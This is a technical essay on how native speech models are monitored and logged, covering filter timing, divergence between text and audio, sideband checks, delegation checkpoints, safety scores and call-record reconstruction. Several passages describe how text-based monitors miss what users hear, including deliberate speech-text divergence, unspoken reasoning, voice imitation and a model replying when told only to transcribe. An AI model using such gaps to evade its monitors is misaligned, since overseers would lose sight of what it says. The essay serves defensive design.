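Moshi produces the first text token of a word about 80 milliseconds before the sound of that word, so a filter that checks single words has only that long to react. If a word has three tokens, the user is already hearing the start of it when the last token appears. For a filter to check a whole sentence before the user hears any of it, the operator would have to delay the sound by more than five seconds.

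Yao and colleagues changed this in FLM-Audio, a full-duplex model with a structure similar to Moshi's. It writes whole sentences without padding between the words, at 12.5 tokens a second, and starts speaking two steps after it starts writing. It finishes writing the example sentence after about a second and a half, when it has spoken roughly a quarter of it. They made the change because they suspected that breaking sentences into separately timed words weakens the underlying text model's language ability. In a small comparison on 5% of their data, the continuous text led to fewer recognition errors (18.2% against 22.3%) and a better score on a common-sense test (61.6% against 58.3%).

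Alibaba's Thinker generates text faster still. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives theoretical times for a single user. The larger version, Plus, produces its first text token after 162 milliseconds, another every 17 milliseconds, and its first sound after 435 milliseconds. The smaller version, Flash, produces its first token after 80 milliseconds, another about every 6 milliseconds, and its first sound after 235 milliseconds.

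The table applies the published rates to the example sentence, counting from the first text token and assuming the Thinker generates text at a steady speed. The last column gives the extra wait if a filter must check the whole sentence before the user hears anything, excluding the time the filter itself takes.

| Model | First sound | Sentence fully written | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 0.08 s | 5.4 s | 5.3 s |
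| FLM-Audio | 0.24 s | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 0.27 s | 0.33 s | 0.06 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 0.16 s | 0.11 s | none |

Checking each sentence before the user hears it would add very little delay to Qwen3.5-Omni. The same check would eliminate the quick response that Moshi was designed for, so it is more realistic to run a check while Moshi speaks and cut it off after a forbidden word.

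However, text that runs far ahead of the speech makes a worse record. In one of the freight calls, the log contained a question that the caller never heard because he had interrupted the agent. The same could happen with FLM-Audio if a user interrupts when the model has written a whole sentence but not finished saying it. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on speech models that reason, describes Moshi's text as a word-level transcript synchronised with the speech. This makes it a more useful record of an interruption, because the log shows where Moshi stopped. Operators of the other models would also need to record how far the audio had got.

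### How often the speech departs from the text

The model generates the sound from the text and other inputs, but nothing forces the sound to match the text. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese spoken conversation, warns that a model's written and spoken answers may differ in content, so scoring the text alone is not enough. It measures agreement by transcribing the spoken answer with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the written answer. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words to add, remove or change to make the two match, as a percentage of the words in the written answer.

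Alibaba published such rates for three generations of Qwen-Omni on the same test, in which the model reads a given text aloud in a voice copied from a sample. In English the rate fell from 2.33% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 1.39% for Qwen3-Omni and 1.26% for Qwen3.5-Omni, or about one word in 80. In Chinese it fell from 1.42% to 1.07% and then 0.99%. FLM-Audio scored 2.95% in English and 2.10% in Chinese. The closest figure for Moshi is 4.7%, from a different English test of its text-to-speech version, with the text two seconds ahead of the speech. In conversation, Moshi's speech could match its text more or less closely than that.

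Some of these errors come from the recogniser. In a separate test in nine further languages, Alibaba ran the same recogniser on recordings of people and on Qwen3.5-Omni's speech. The error rate was higher for the people in all nine languages; in Hebrew, it was 16.2% for the people and 7.9% for the model. This is presumably because the model's speech was easier to transcribe, not because it read Hebrew more accurately than native speakers. The true rate of disagreement in English may therefore be well below 1.26%. But a recogniser can also hide a mistake by transcribing a mangled word as the one that fits the sentence.

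An average is a poor guide to how serious the mistakes are. Alibaba lists skipped words, mispronunciations and badly read numbers as problems that arise when text and speech are misaligned. A skipped "um" is harmless, but if the speech drops the "not" from "do not take both tablets", the listener hears the opposite advice while the written reply still looks safe. In a freight negotiation, a misread number could change the price.

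Qwen3.5-Omni reduces these problems by placing text and audio tokens in a single sequence and preventing the speech from running ahead of the text, though it can lag behind. If a reply has 20 text tokens and 70 slices of sound, there are 3.5 slices per text token. At any point, the model may have produced at most 3.5 slices for each text token so far, so after 4 text tokens it can have produced no more than 14 slices.

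The Talker's size can also affect how closely the speech matches the text. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model with a Thinker and a Talker, and compares the Thinker's text with a transcript of the Talker's speech. It also tests narrower Talkers and concludes that a Talker can't be made very small just because the Thinker has already planned the words. A company that shrinks the Talker to save money could therefore end up checking text that differs more from the speech its users hear.

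All these tests use ordinary material, so they do not measure whether someone could deliberately make the model's speech differ from its text, for example with an unusual voice sample. For a safety filter, this possibility may matter more than the average error rate, because an attacker needs only the rare cases where the two differ.

The text and speech can also differ by design. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) trained a version of Moshi to work through mathematics problems in its text stream without saying the steps aloud. This was about as accurate as reasoning in speech and took about a third as many tokens, an average of 119 instead of 369. A monitor that reads the text stream gets the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which may reveal a problem early. But the text is no longer a transcript of the speech, so the log needs to mark which words the user heard.

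### Tone, voice and the user's side

Even if Moshi's text matches its speech word for word, the text does not determine how Moshi says those words. Kyutai fine-tuned Moshi on synthetic speech in the voice of an actor who had recorded more than 70 speaking styles, and Moshi could speak the same text tokens in many of those styles. Kyutai acknowledged that irony and tone also carry meaning, but it tested Moshi for harmful content using only its text, much as OpenAI had scored GPT-4o's answers from transcripts. Moshi scored 83 out of 100, between the open text models Mistral (75) and Falcon (88), and well below GPT-4 (99).

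*JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a model whose Thinker can put some of the tone into writing, as an instruction for how the Talker should speak. A filter could check this instruction along with the words. The instruction is optional, and without one the Talker determines the style. It also records only the requested tone, so to find out what the user heard, an operator has to examine the audio, as *TELEVAL* does by running an emotion classifier on the spoken answers.

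Moshi's text stream also doesn't show whose voice the model is using, so it would not reveal whether Moshi had begun to imitate the person it is talking to, as GPT-4o occasionally did. Kyutai tested for this by generating 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic speaker, then using a speaker recognition model to compare each stretch of Moshi's speech with samples of both voices. In 98.7% of cases the speech was closer to Moshi's own voice, and this did not get worse as conversations went on. Kyutai concluded that training Moshi on one consistent voice was enough, without a classifier like OpenAI's. But the other 1.3% amounts to 133 cases, or more than one per hour of conversation. Some are probably errors by the speaker recognition model, and speech can be slightly closer to the other voice without being a convincing imitation.

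The largest gap in the text log is the user's speech. Kyutai left a user transcript out of Moshi because it would be hard to produce in real time and would require an external speech recogniser, which it wanted to avoid. Qwen-Omni's Thinker also works directly from the audio, without transcribing it first. If a user asks for something forbidden and the model replies "I can't help with that", the log contains the refusal but not the request.

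FLM-Audio shows that a native model can learn to transcribe the speech it receives. During one stage of training, the model transcribed each request in its text stream before answering. A version that skipped this stage scored 4.6 out of 10 for following spoken instructions, against 6.6 for the full model. Yao and colleagues removed the transcripts in the final stage so that the model would answer directly from the sound and respond as quickly as Moshi.

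If they had kept the transcripts, the log would have contained both sides of the conversation, though the model could still have used the audio too. An operator of the finished model has to run a separate recogniser on the user's speech, or try to decode the missing words from the model's hidden states.

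## GPT-Live: checking a model that listens and speaks at once

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice mode again, this time switching from a native model that took turns to GPT-Live, which listens and speaks continuously. Without turns, a filter has no finished message to approve, so developers must either check speech as it comes out or delay it. GPT-Live also passes harder tasks to a text model, which gives developers a new place to check requests and actions in writing.

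### A voice model with a text model behind it

The previous system, Advanced Voice Mode, could mistake a short pause or a passing noise for the end of a turn and interrupt the user. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while someone is talking and stay quiet while they think. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announced the model's release to developers in September, reports that it interrupted learners at the language-tutoring company Speak almost 80% less often than turn-based systems did.

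GPT-Live delegates web searches, difficult reasoning and longer tasks to another model, which works in the background while GPT-Live keeps talking. In ChatGPT, that other model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Developers can choose a different OpenAI model or one from another company. Delegation makes the system much more capable. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites OpenAI's results on a test of finding obscure facts online. GPT-Live answered 75.2% of the questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode.

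At launch OpenAI did not disclose GPT-Live's size, training data, response times or architectural details. Kyutai published the exact order in which Moshi generates text and sound, but OpenAI has described GPT-Live's text only in general terms, advertising that the model "natively" provides a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. It does not explain whether the model uses the user's transcript at all, or whether it writes a reply before speaking it. Developers therefore can't tell from the documentation how far ahead of the sound the text will arrive. The transcript is also an incomplete record of the model's input, because the model's context includes audio tokens that do not appear in the transcript, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Managing GPT-Live sessions*.

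### No finished message to approve

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes that a pipeline can check a complete reply before speaking it. OpenAI's older interface for turn-based voice models also marks the end of each spoken response and can supply a final transcript of what the user said. GPT-Live does neither and instead sends the transcript in fragments, each with approximate start and end times, such as "What is" from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. Fragments can arrive late, and the text of both speakers can grow at the same time. OpenAI advertises built-in turn detection, but its session guide says that no event in the transcript marks a completed turn, so the developer's program has to group the fragments.

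A caller might say "How do I kill" and, after a pause, "a frozen program on my laptop". A filter that judges the first fragment raises a false alarm, but if it waits for the rest, there is no clear point at which to stop waiting, and GPT-Live may already be answering. The same problem arises with the model's own speech, since it may pause mid-answer while still generating the rest.

The loss is greater on the user's side. By the time a credit card number appears in the transcript, GPT-Live has probably already received it as sound, so filtering the transcript can't keep it from the model. A developer whose own server relays the caller's audio could check the audio before passing it on, but this would delay every response.

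Text chatbots have a milder version of this problem because they display answers while still writing them. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence, because checking whole responses comes too late and checking individual tokens provides little context. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a filter to estimate from the beginning of an answer whether the likely continuations are harmful. On a test of streamed text, this filter intervened in time more often and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable filter that looked for the point where the harm began.

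Prediction is attractive for speech because a warning a few words early can make up for the time the check takes. But a predictive filter may cut off an answer that would have ended harmlessly. It would also have to work from GPT-Live's transcript fragments, so a late fragment would leave less warning time.

### Checking while the conversation continues

For most applications, OpenAI recommends concurrent checks. In a browser application, the sound travels directly between the user and OpenAI, so the developer's server opens a second connection, called a sideband, to the same conversation. The server receives the transcript fragments and can send commands through this connection.

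In one of OpenAI's examples, a caller asks an appointment-booking assistant to change another person's booking without permission. The server adds each new fragment to the transcript, and a small, fast model checks the transcript against the developer's rules. Meanwhile, GPT-Live may already be saying "Sure, let me look." If the check finds a violation, the server marks the request as blocked and refuses to run the booking tool. It also cancels related jobs where it can, ignores any results that arrive late and logs the decision. Finally, it sends GPT-Live a corrective instruction, for example to stop speaking, refuse briefly and wait.

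Under OpenAI's guidance, an action that needs approval stays blocked if the check fails or takes too long, but speech continues unless something stops it. For example, if the checking program crashes, GPT-Live can keep talking about the booking even though the caller can't change it.

The corrective instruction is also less reliable than blocking a tool, because it works by influencing the model. The instruction can interrupt speech in progress, but the model may respond before processing all of it. OpenAI's server sends an acknowledgment at about the estimated time the model receives the text, but this does not confirm that the model has stopped talking. OpenAI also tells developers not to copy a user's words into these instructions, because the user could then dictate commands to the model.

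A correction made early in a long call may lose its effect later. When the conversation fills more than 90% of GPT-Live's 128,000-token context, the system starts a fresh copy of the voice model. OpenAI gives the new copy the developer's original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, which include recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. OpenAI warns that older details may be lost. A developer who needs a block to last for the whole call should therefore enforce it in the application instead of relying on the model's context.

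A developer can be sure of silencing GPT-Live only by controlling the audio player or the server that relays the sound. The application can then mute the output and discard any audio waiting to play, but it cannot take back what the caller has already heard. Muting the caller's microphone does not stop the model from speaking, and the sideband cannot control playback by itself.

The sideband also supplies copies of the incoming and outgoing sound, so a developer can check more than the transcript. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a system in which one part analyses the recording for risky sounds and voice characteristics, while another transcribes it and checks the words. The system then combines their scores to allow or block the audio. On GPT-Live's output, such a check could detect a scream or an imitated voice that the transcript leaves out. Like GPT-4o's voice classifier, it would need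 to receive some of the sound before it could react.

### Holding speech back

A developer who needs every word checked before the caller hears it can make the concurrent check a blocking one. In the method OpenAI describes, the application buffers GPT-Live's audio instead of playing it, divides it into segments at pauses, and waits for each segment's transcript. If the segment passes the check, the application plays it. If the segment fails, the transcript is missing, or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio and uses a safe fallback prepared by the developer.

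The following numbers illustrate the choice between concurrent and blocking checks, but they are not measurements of GPT-Live. Suppose the assistant speaks 2.5 words a second, a forbidden word appears in the transcript just as the assistant says it, and the check takes another 1.5 seconds.

| | Speech continues during the check | Speech waits for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Further words the caller hears | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, or about four | None |
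| Delay added to the speech | None | 1.5 seconds |

When speech continues, the caller also hears the forbidden word itself and any words GPT-Live speaks before an interruption takes effect. Checking whole sentences takes longer, as it would with Moshi. If GPT-Live produces sound no faster than it speaks, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to collect and 1.5 seconds to check, so the caller hears the first word 5.5 seconds late.

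Buffering audio in the player can reduce the number of words the caller hears before playback stops. If the player is one second behind the model and discards its queued audio when the check finds a problem, the caller hears only the remaining half second, or about one word.

The harm four words can do depends on their content. If the system cuts the model off after four words, someone who wants instructions for making a weapon gains little, but the model could already have revealed a patient's diagnosis to the wrong caller. A developer could therefore use concurrent checks for most conversations and hold speech back only where a few words could do serious harm.

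Buffering creates another problem, because speech that the application discards remains in GPT-Live's context. Suppose the application withholds a sentence that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. If the caller then asks "How many?", the model may answer "Two, as I said," even though the caller never heard the recommendation. The application has to check this answer too, and it may miss the error if it checks only the new sentence. OpenAI advises developers to test how conversations continue after withheld audio. Developers also have to mark the discarded sentences in the log.

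### Delegation as a new place to check

Delegation restores some of the text that a pipeline would have had. GPT-Live communicates with the caller in sound, but the text model behind it works from written context and returns written results. It also requests tools in writing, with the name of each tool and the details of the action. These points allow blocking checks that do not hold up the conversation:

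```
caller's sound -> GPT-Live -> sound to the caller

written context -> [filter] -> text model
text model -> tool request -> [permission check] -> tool
text model -> written result -> [filter] -> GPT-Live
```

How many of these checks a developer can use depends on who runs the text model. OpenAI offers two arrangements:

| | OpenAI's service manages the text model | The developer manages the text model |
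|---|---|---|
| Source of the written context | OpenAI's service supplies it | The developer's program assembles it |
| Filter before the text model | No, the service calls the model directly | Yes |
| Permission check on the developer's own tools | Yes | Yes |
| Filter before the result reaches GPT-Live | No, the result can return directly | Yes |

When OpenAI manages the text model, the developer's program still runs the developer's own functions, such as changing a booking, and can refuse to run them. But OpenAI runs its hosted tools, such as web search, automatically. The status events it forwards to the developer also omit the text model's input, so they are not an exact record of what the model received.

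A developer who manages the text model can keep that record, but their program first has to work out the request from the transcript and its own records. The notification from GPT-Live contains an identifier and a time, without the caller's words or a description of the task, and may arrive before the transcript of the caller's sentence is complete. Like the language model in a pipeline, the text model is also exposed to transcription errors. If the transcript has "fifty" where the caller said "fifteen", the text model may act on the wrong number even if GPT-Live interpreted the speech correctly.

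The permission check is the most valuable of these controls because it does not depend on either model working correctly. In the booking example, the application can compare the caller's identity with the booking before it changes anything. A spoken refusal is not enough, because GPT-Live could refuse the request while the text model changes the booking anyway. OpenAI therefore tells developers to verify the booking record and the spoken response separately.

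Timing can still cause mistakes. If a caller asks for Thursday and then says "Actually, Friday instead," the text model may already be working on the Thursday booking. Stopping GPT-Live's speech does not stop that work. OpenAI suggests numbering each version of the request and clearing any earlier confirmation. The application can then compare the numbers before it books and discard results for the Thursday request.

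The caller's audio does not automatically go to the text model, so that model does not receive tone of voice, background noise or the beep of an answering machine. To detect answering machines, OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call to a separate audio model used only for that task. The text model also does not receive greetings, brief clarifications or anything else GPT-Live answers without delegating. A filter on delegated work therefore cannot check these exchanges, such as when a caller says "I'm fine" through tears and GPT-Live responds by itself.

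A filter on the written results also doesn't see the final wording. OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the results it reads aloud, so the filter can approve "Thursday at 2 PM is available; no booking has been made" and the caller may still hear "You're all set for Thursday." Holding back the written result does not prevent this kind of error, because GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits. To catch it, a developer has to check the spoken output as well.

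OpenAI relies on the same boundary in its risk assessment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), when GPT-Live delegates work on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the safeguards of the text model doing the work apply. GPT-Live itself can't run code and had little access to tools of its own at launch. OpenAI judged that GPT-Live could not plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level in those fields without delegation.

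### OpenAI's safeguards and evaluations

OpenAI also runs its own checks on what the user says and what GPT-Live generates during the conversation. If these checks detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or end the conversation. In applications built by other developers, OpenAI's moderation can cut off the model's response partway through or close the session.

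In the system card, OpenAI describes these safeguards as "designed to be on par" with those for its text models. Most of the evidence in the card is about how safely the models respond to difficult requests, rather than about the safeguards. OpenAI built two sets of tests. One used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, chosen around cases that Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) had handled poorly. The other used requests that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The table gives the scores for the larger model, GPT-Live-1, and for AVM. Higher scores are safer.

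| Topic | AVM, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | AVM, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
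| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large in both tests. But the way OpenAI chose the real recordings favours GPT-Live, because any different model would probably do better by chance on some of the worst cases of GPT-Live's predecessor. OpenAI also ran the evaluations with delegation, as in the released product, and did not separate the two models' contributions, so some of the safer answers may be due to GPT-5.5.

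These tests are closer to ordinary use than the ones OpenAI had adapted for GPT-4o, which used written prompts read by a synthetic voice. OpenAI transcribed the real recordings, generated a response to each and judged whether it was safe, but the company does not specify whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript. If the model received only the transcript, the test could not measure how it responds to a user's tone.

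On real recordings, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI introduced a test with this name for its text models in 2025, to check whether answers broke its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. If the voice score works the same way, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI calls the change slight and says it is not statistically significant, but did not publish the number of recordings. With two independent samples and the usual 5% threshold, a drop of this size would become significant at about 270 recordings per model, so the test was probably smaller than that and could easily have missed a real decline.

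GPT-Live's score on emotional reliance improved from 0.72 to 0.91 in the synthetic test, but this is only weakly reassuring. OpenAI explains that the synthetic requests present clear, deliberately constructed risks, whereas real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and users keep trying to steer the model. Emotional reliance usually develops over many exchanges, so the real recordings are probably the better guide. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, scored 0.78 on them, the same as its predecessor.

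OpenAI has since replaced both models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a lighter version called Quip. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, OpenAI found that the new models did worse in four areas, including mental health and emotional reliance, and plans to investigate. The report doesn't give the size of the decline, but a second drop on emotional reliance makes the first harder to dismiss as chance.

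Red teamers also tested GPT-Live with impersonation, scams, speaker identification, childlike voices and distorted audio, among other things. To test the model's own training, OpenAI had them work without the system-level safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its fixes for the problems they found were robust, but published no success rates.

Little evidence supports the claim that the live safeguards are on par with those for text. The published scores compare GPT-Live only with Advanced Voice Mode, and the red teamers worked with the live safeguards turned off. OpenAI does not report how much unsafe speech the live checks catch, how often they interrupt harmless conversations, or how many words a user hears before the checks act. It did publish the recall and precision of its voice classifier for GPT-4o.

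## The record of an insurance call: transcripts, recordings and replay

Live checks miss things, so companies also need to work out afterwards what happened in a conversation. With a native model, an investigator has to reconstruct the call from a parallel transcript, any saved recording, and the actions the system took.

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide for developers, includes logs of test calls to an insurance claims line. The agent runs on gpt-realtime, a native model that takes turns, through OpenAI's Realtime API. Its instructions are to collect the caller's name and policy number and the type of accident, ask about injuries and witnesses, then read the claim back and submit it.

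In one call, the log contains three versions of the policy number:

| Moment | Where the text comes from | Policy number |
|---|---|---|
| The caller gives the number | A separate speech recogniser | AG007-PX75 |
| The caller gives the number | A second run of gpt-realtime | X007-PX75 |
| The agent reads it back | Text of the agent's speech | EG007-PX75 |
| The caller corrects it | Both transcripts | X007-PX75 |
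| The agent confirms the correction | Text of the agent's speech | EG007-PX75 |

The agent thanks the caller for the correction, repeats the same wrong number and moves on to the type of accident.

Suppose the insurer then loses the claim and the caller complains. The right number was almost certainly X007-PX75, because both transcripts of the correction show it and it fits the insurer's format of four characters, a hyphen and four more. The number the model was using is harder to establish. The model may have recognized the "X" incorrectly, or recognized it correctly and then spoken it incorrectly.

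In tests of GPT-Live at Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, the model sometimes captured a code correctly and then read it back wrongly (Brückner, 2026, *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*). With simpler instructions, its read-back accuracy was as much as 40 percentage points lower in some tests.

On a real claims line, the best evidence would be the number the agent entered in the claims system. OpenAI's demonstration has no tool for submitting a claim, so its log cannot settle the question.

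### A transcript from another model

The Realtime API uses a separate ASR model to transcribe the caller's speech in parallel. OpenAI's API reference, *Realtime*, warns that the transcript may differ from the Realtime model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide".

Transcription starts when the caller's turn ends and runs alongside the reply, so the transcript can arrive before or after the agent's answer. A log sorted by arrival time may show an answer above its question. In one of OpenAI's printed calls, the log shows the agent giving the caller's name before the caller asks about it. Developers can restore the order by storing the identifier that links each transcript to its turn. Transcription can also fail for a turn, and the API then sends a separate error. A developer who does not log that error may later find a gap and not know whether the caller was silent.

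*Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a post by Royi on LiveKit's developer forum, describes test calls in Hebrew. The agent seemed to understand the calls, but much of the stored transcript was wrong or gibberish. Royi asked how to record the transcript that the model itself was using. LiveKit replied that no such transcript exists, because the model works from the audio.

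LiveKit can send a copy of the caller's audio to another recogniser without delaying the conversation. Royi tried this, but the monitoring dashboard still showed text from the original recogniser. With that recogniser turned off, correct Hebrew appeared in a separate stream of events, but the caller's side of the dashboard was blank. An investigator therefore needs to know which recogniser produced a stored transcript, so a good log would include its name and version with every turn.

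### How a wrong word misleads a filter

In a simple example from OpenAI's guide, the recogniser writes "I had otoo accident", while the agent correctly answers that the caller had an auto accident. Sathurshanath describes a worse mismatch in *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum. Google's native voice model responded sensibly when the developer said "My wifi doesn't work", but the transcript read "My wife isn't well". Other developers replied that they had similar problems with later versions, including Gemini Live 3.8.

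The table applies these errors, and two from OpenAI's logged calls, to keyword filters that an insurer might use.

| Caller's words | Logged words | Effect on a filter |
|---|---|---|
| "auto accident" | "otoo accident" | A search for car claims misses the call |
| "My wifi doesn't work" | "My wife isn't well" | An alert for illness or injury goes off by mistake |
| "this is important" | Nothing | A filter for urgent requests misses the call |
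| "X007-PX75" | "AG007-PX75" | A search for the policy number misses this turn |

A search that tolerates spelling mistakes would probably find "otoo accident". "My wife isn't well" is harder to catch because it is an ordinary sentence, and the only clue to the error is the agent's reply about the internet connection. A program could compare each logged request with the reply and flag pairs that don't fit, so that someone can listen to the recording. This works only if the agent understood the caller and answered sensibly.

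The most worrying errors are sentences that nobody said. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on thousands of speech segments in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence or made up a false association. If the same rate applied independently to each turn of a call with 30 caller turns, the chance of at least one invention would be:

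1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

The figure for a claims line could be much lower or higher. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and newer recognisers may produce less invented text. But OpenAI still offers Whisper to developers, so the result is still relevant.

Brückner's more recent tests used telephone-quality audio, which is closer to a real call. They compared GPT-Live's own transcripts with those of dedicated recognisers from Microsoft Azure and Deepgram, using about 20,000 samples each in English and German. On ordinary speech, GPT-Live's word error rate was within about three percentage points of the others. On codes made of letters and digits, its accuracy was competitive in English but 9 to 21 percentage points lower than the others' in German. Brückner published these gaps without the underlying error rates, so readers cannot tell how often any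 of the systems failed.

A German insurer might therefore want a dedicated recogniser for policy numbers. But the more accurate transcript is not always the better evidence of what the system did. In Brückner's English and German code tests, GPT-Live's transcript matched the value the system passed on for further work, apart from capitals and punctuation. If GPT-Live misheard a number, an investigator might need both transcripts, GPT-Live's to help explain why the insurer opened the wrong file and the dedicated recogniser's to help establish what the caller had said.

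### Asking the same model again

OpenAI's guide proposes using gpt-realtime itself to transcribe the caller. After each turn, the application sends a second request over the same connection, asking the model to transcribe the caller's words exactly. The transcript is not added to the conversation, which continues normally.

This can work better than a separate recogniser because the model can use earlier turns to resolve unclear words. In one test call, the caller spelled out their name early on. When the name came up again, gpt-realtime wrote it correctly and the recogniser did not. In another call, the recogniser wrote the name in Arabic script.

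The method is more expensive, especially if the model receives the whole conversation each time:

| | Whole conversation | Latest turn only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general estimate, compared with a recogniser | 16–22 times the cost | 3–5 times the cost |
| Re-transcription in a logged test call | $0.041 | $0.013 |
| Recogniser in the same call | $0.0021 | $0.0026 |
| Ratio in that call | 19 | 5 |

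For 100,000 calls like the first one, re-transcription would cost about $4,100 and the recogniser about $210. The gap widens with longer calls, because every request processes all the earlier turns again. If all turns are equally long, the model processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns' worth of sound in a call with *n* turns, which is 21 for 6 turns and 465 for 30. However, the API charges much less for material it has recently processed.

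The figure for the latest turn only may be too low, because OpenAI's log lists no audio input for these requests. The model almost certainly needed audio to transcribe the caller.

Re-transcription also introduces its own errors. In one call, gpt-realtime dropped several letters from the middle of a spelled-out name that the recogniser had captured in full. It also transcribed the caller's opening "Hello" as "Hello. How can I help you today?" The extra sentence sounds like a call-centre agent's reply, so the model probably started answering the caller despite its instructions.

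A transcript made in a second run does not record what happened in the first, even if the transcript is accurate. In the policy-number call, gpt-realtime processed the caller's answer twice. It transcribed the answer as X007-PX75 but read back EG007-PX75 when acting as the agent. An investigator who had only the transcript might conclude that the agent had got the number right.

Several differences between the runs could explain this. The transcription request used different instructions and included only the latest turn, whereas the agent had the whole conversation. The agent also had more to do, and a model that can transcribe a sentence correctly as its only task can still lose a letter while answering a caller and following a long script. The difference may also be partly due to chance.

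The text that a model sends to a tool is often better evidence than the built-in transcript, because it comes from the run that handled the call. One developer who replied to Sathurshanath has Gemini Live pass each request to a tool as text. When the developer spoke Chinese, the built-in transcript sometimes came out in Japanese or Korean, but the tool received correct Chinese. The model still wrote this text, so it may differ from the caller's words. The same developer tells the model to correct the request from context before sending it, which helps the tool carry out the request but makes the text less reliable as a quotation.

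### Who keeps the recording

With a recording, an investigator can check the disputed words directly. They can also hear a caller crying or a second person whispering answers.

The record is available only if someone has kept it. The table summarises the retention rules in OpenAI's developer documentation. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its own policies, and these logs may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses.

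| Arrangement | OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Recording for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Realtime API, default settings | Up to 30 days | None |
| GPT-Live, default settings | Up to 30 days | None |
| GPT-Live, storage turned on | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Either, with zero data retention | No customer content | None |

OpenAI may keep the monitoring logs longer if the law requires it. Customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data can request zero data retention, which OpenAI must approve. Zero data retention overrides a developer's request to store a GPT-Live session.

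An insurer that wants OpenAI to keep its data in Europe must first get approval for special retention controls. If it chooses zero data retention, it has to make its own recordings.

GPT-Live's stored recording is a stereo file, with the caller in the left channel and the agent in the right. This helps when people talk over each other. In the freight call where an "ok" became a deal, an investigator with a stereo file could listen to the caller's murmur by itself and find exactly where it fell in the agent's sentence. A speech recogniser can also process each channel separately, so it doesn't have to work out who is talking.

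The Realtime API does not store a file of the call, but during a session a developer can retrieve the noise-reduced audio of a single caller turn. This audio is closer to what the model received than a recording from the caller's phone. For example, the phone recording would still contain a quiet "not" that noise reduction had removed from the retrieved audio.

What the agent said and what the caller heard can also differ. A monitoring server receives copies of the audio, but according to OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, the copy of the caller's audio doesn't confirm that the model used it, and the copy of the agent's speech can have gaps and doesn't show when the caller heard it.

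This matters for announcements such as "this call may be recorded". OpenAI advises developers to check both the model's wording and the playback before marking such a disclosure as delivered. If exact wording is important, the application can play a prepared recording instead, which also makes it easier to log when the announcement finished.

Interruptions create another gap in the record. The Realtime API generates speech faster than the caller hears it, so an interrupted agent may have generated several sentences that never played. The application can report how much the caller heard, and the server then cuts the rest of the audio so that the model doesn't respond as if the caller had heard everything. But the server also deletes the text of the interrupted message, including the part the caller heard. A developer who wants a complete record has to save the original text and the cut-off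 time separately.

ChatGPT's voice history adds another layer of interpretation. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of ChatGPT, including some safety systems, still need separate messages from the user and the assistant. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to divide GPT-Live's continuous conversation into turns. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change until the server's confidence is high enough to finalise it. A brief "okay" from the assistant may not get its own message, and the display keeps the assistant's answers coherent even when the user speaks in the middle of one. This makes the conversation easier to read, but an investigator needs the recording to settle a dispute over whether someone agreed before or after hearing a condition.

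### What a replay can establish

A developer can also continue a stored GPT-Live conversation as a test, which OpenAI calls forking. A new session starts with the saved conversation as its history and uses the same voice model, voice and original instructions. The developer can create many forks and play the same next sentence to each. They can also change the text model that handles delegated work and compare the results.

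A fork always starts at the end of the recording, which limits its use in investigations. If the agent misread the policy number in the second minute of a nine-minute call, every fork begins seven minutes too late. OpenAI recommends ending a test session just before the moment of interest, but this doesn't help with real calls, because nobody knows in advance where they will go wrong.

An investigator could instead play the caller's side of the recording to a new session from the beginning. But the new agent may ask its questions in a different order, and the recorded caller can't adapt, so the agent might ask for a date and receive a phone number. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents uses saved recordings only for single requests, and simulated callers for whole conversations.

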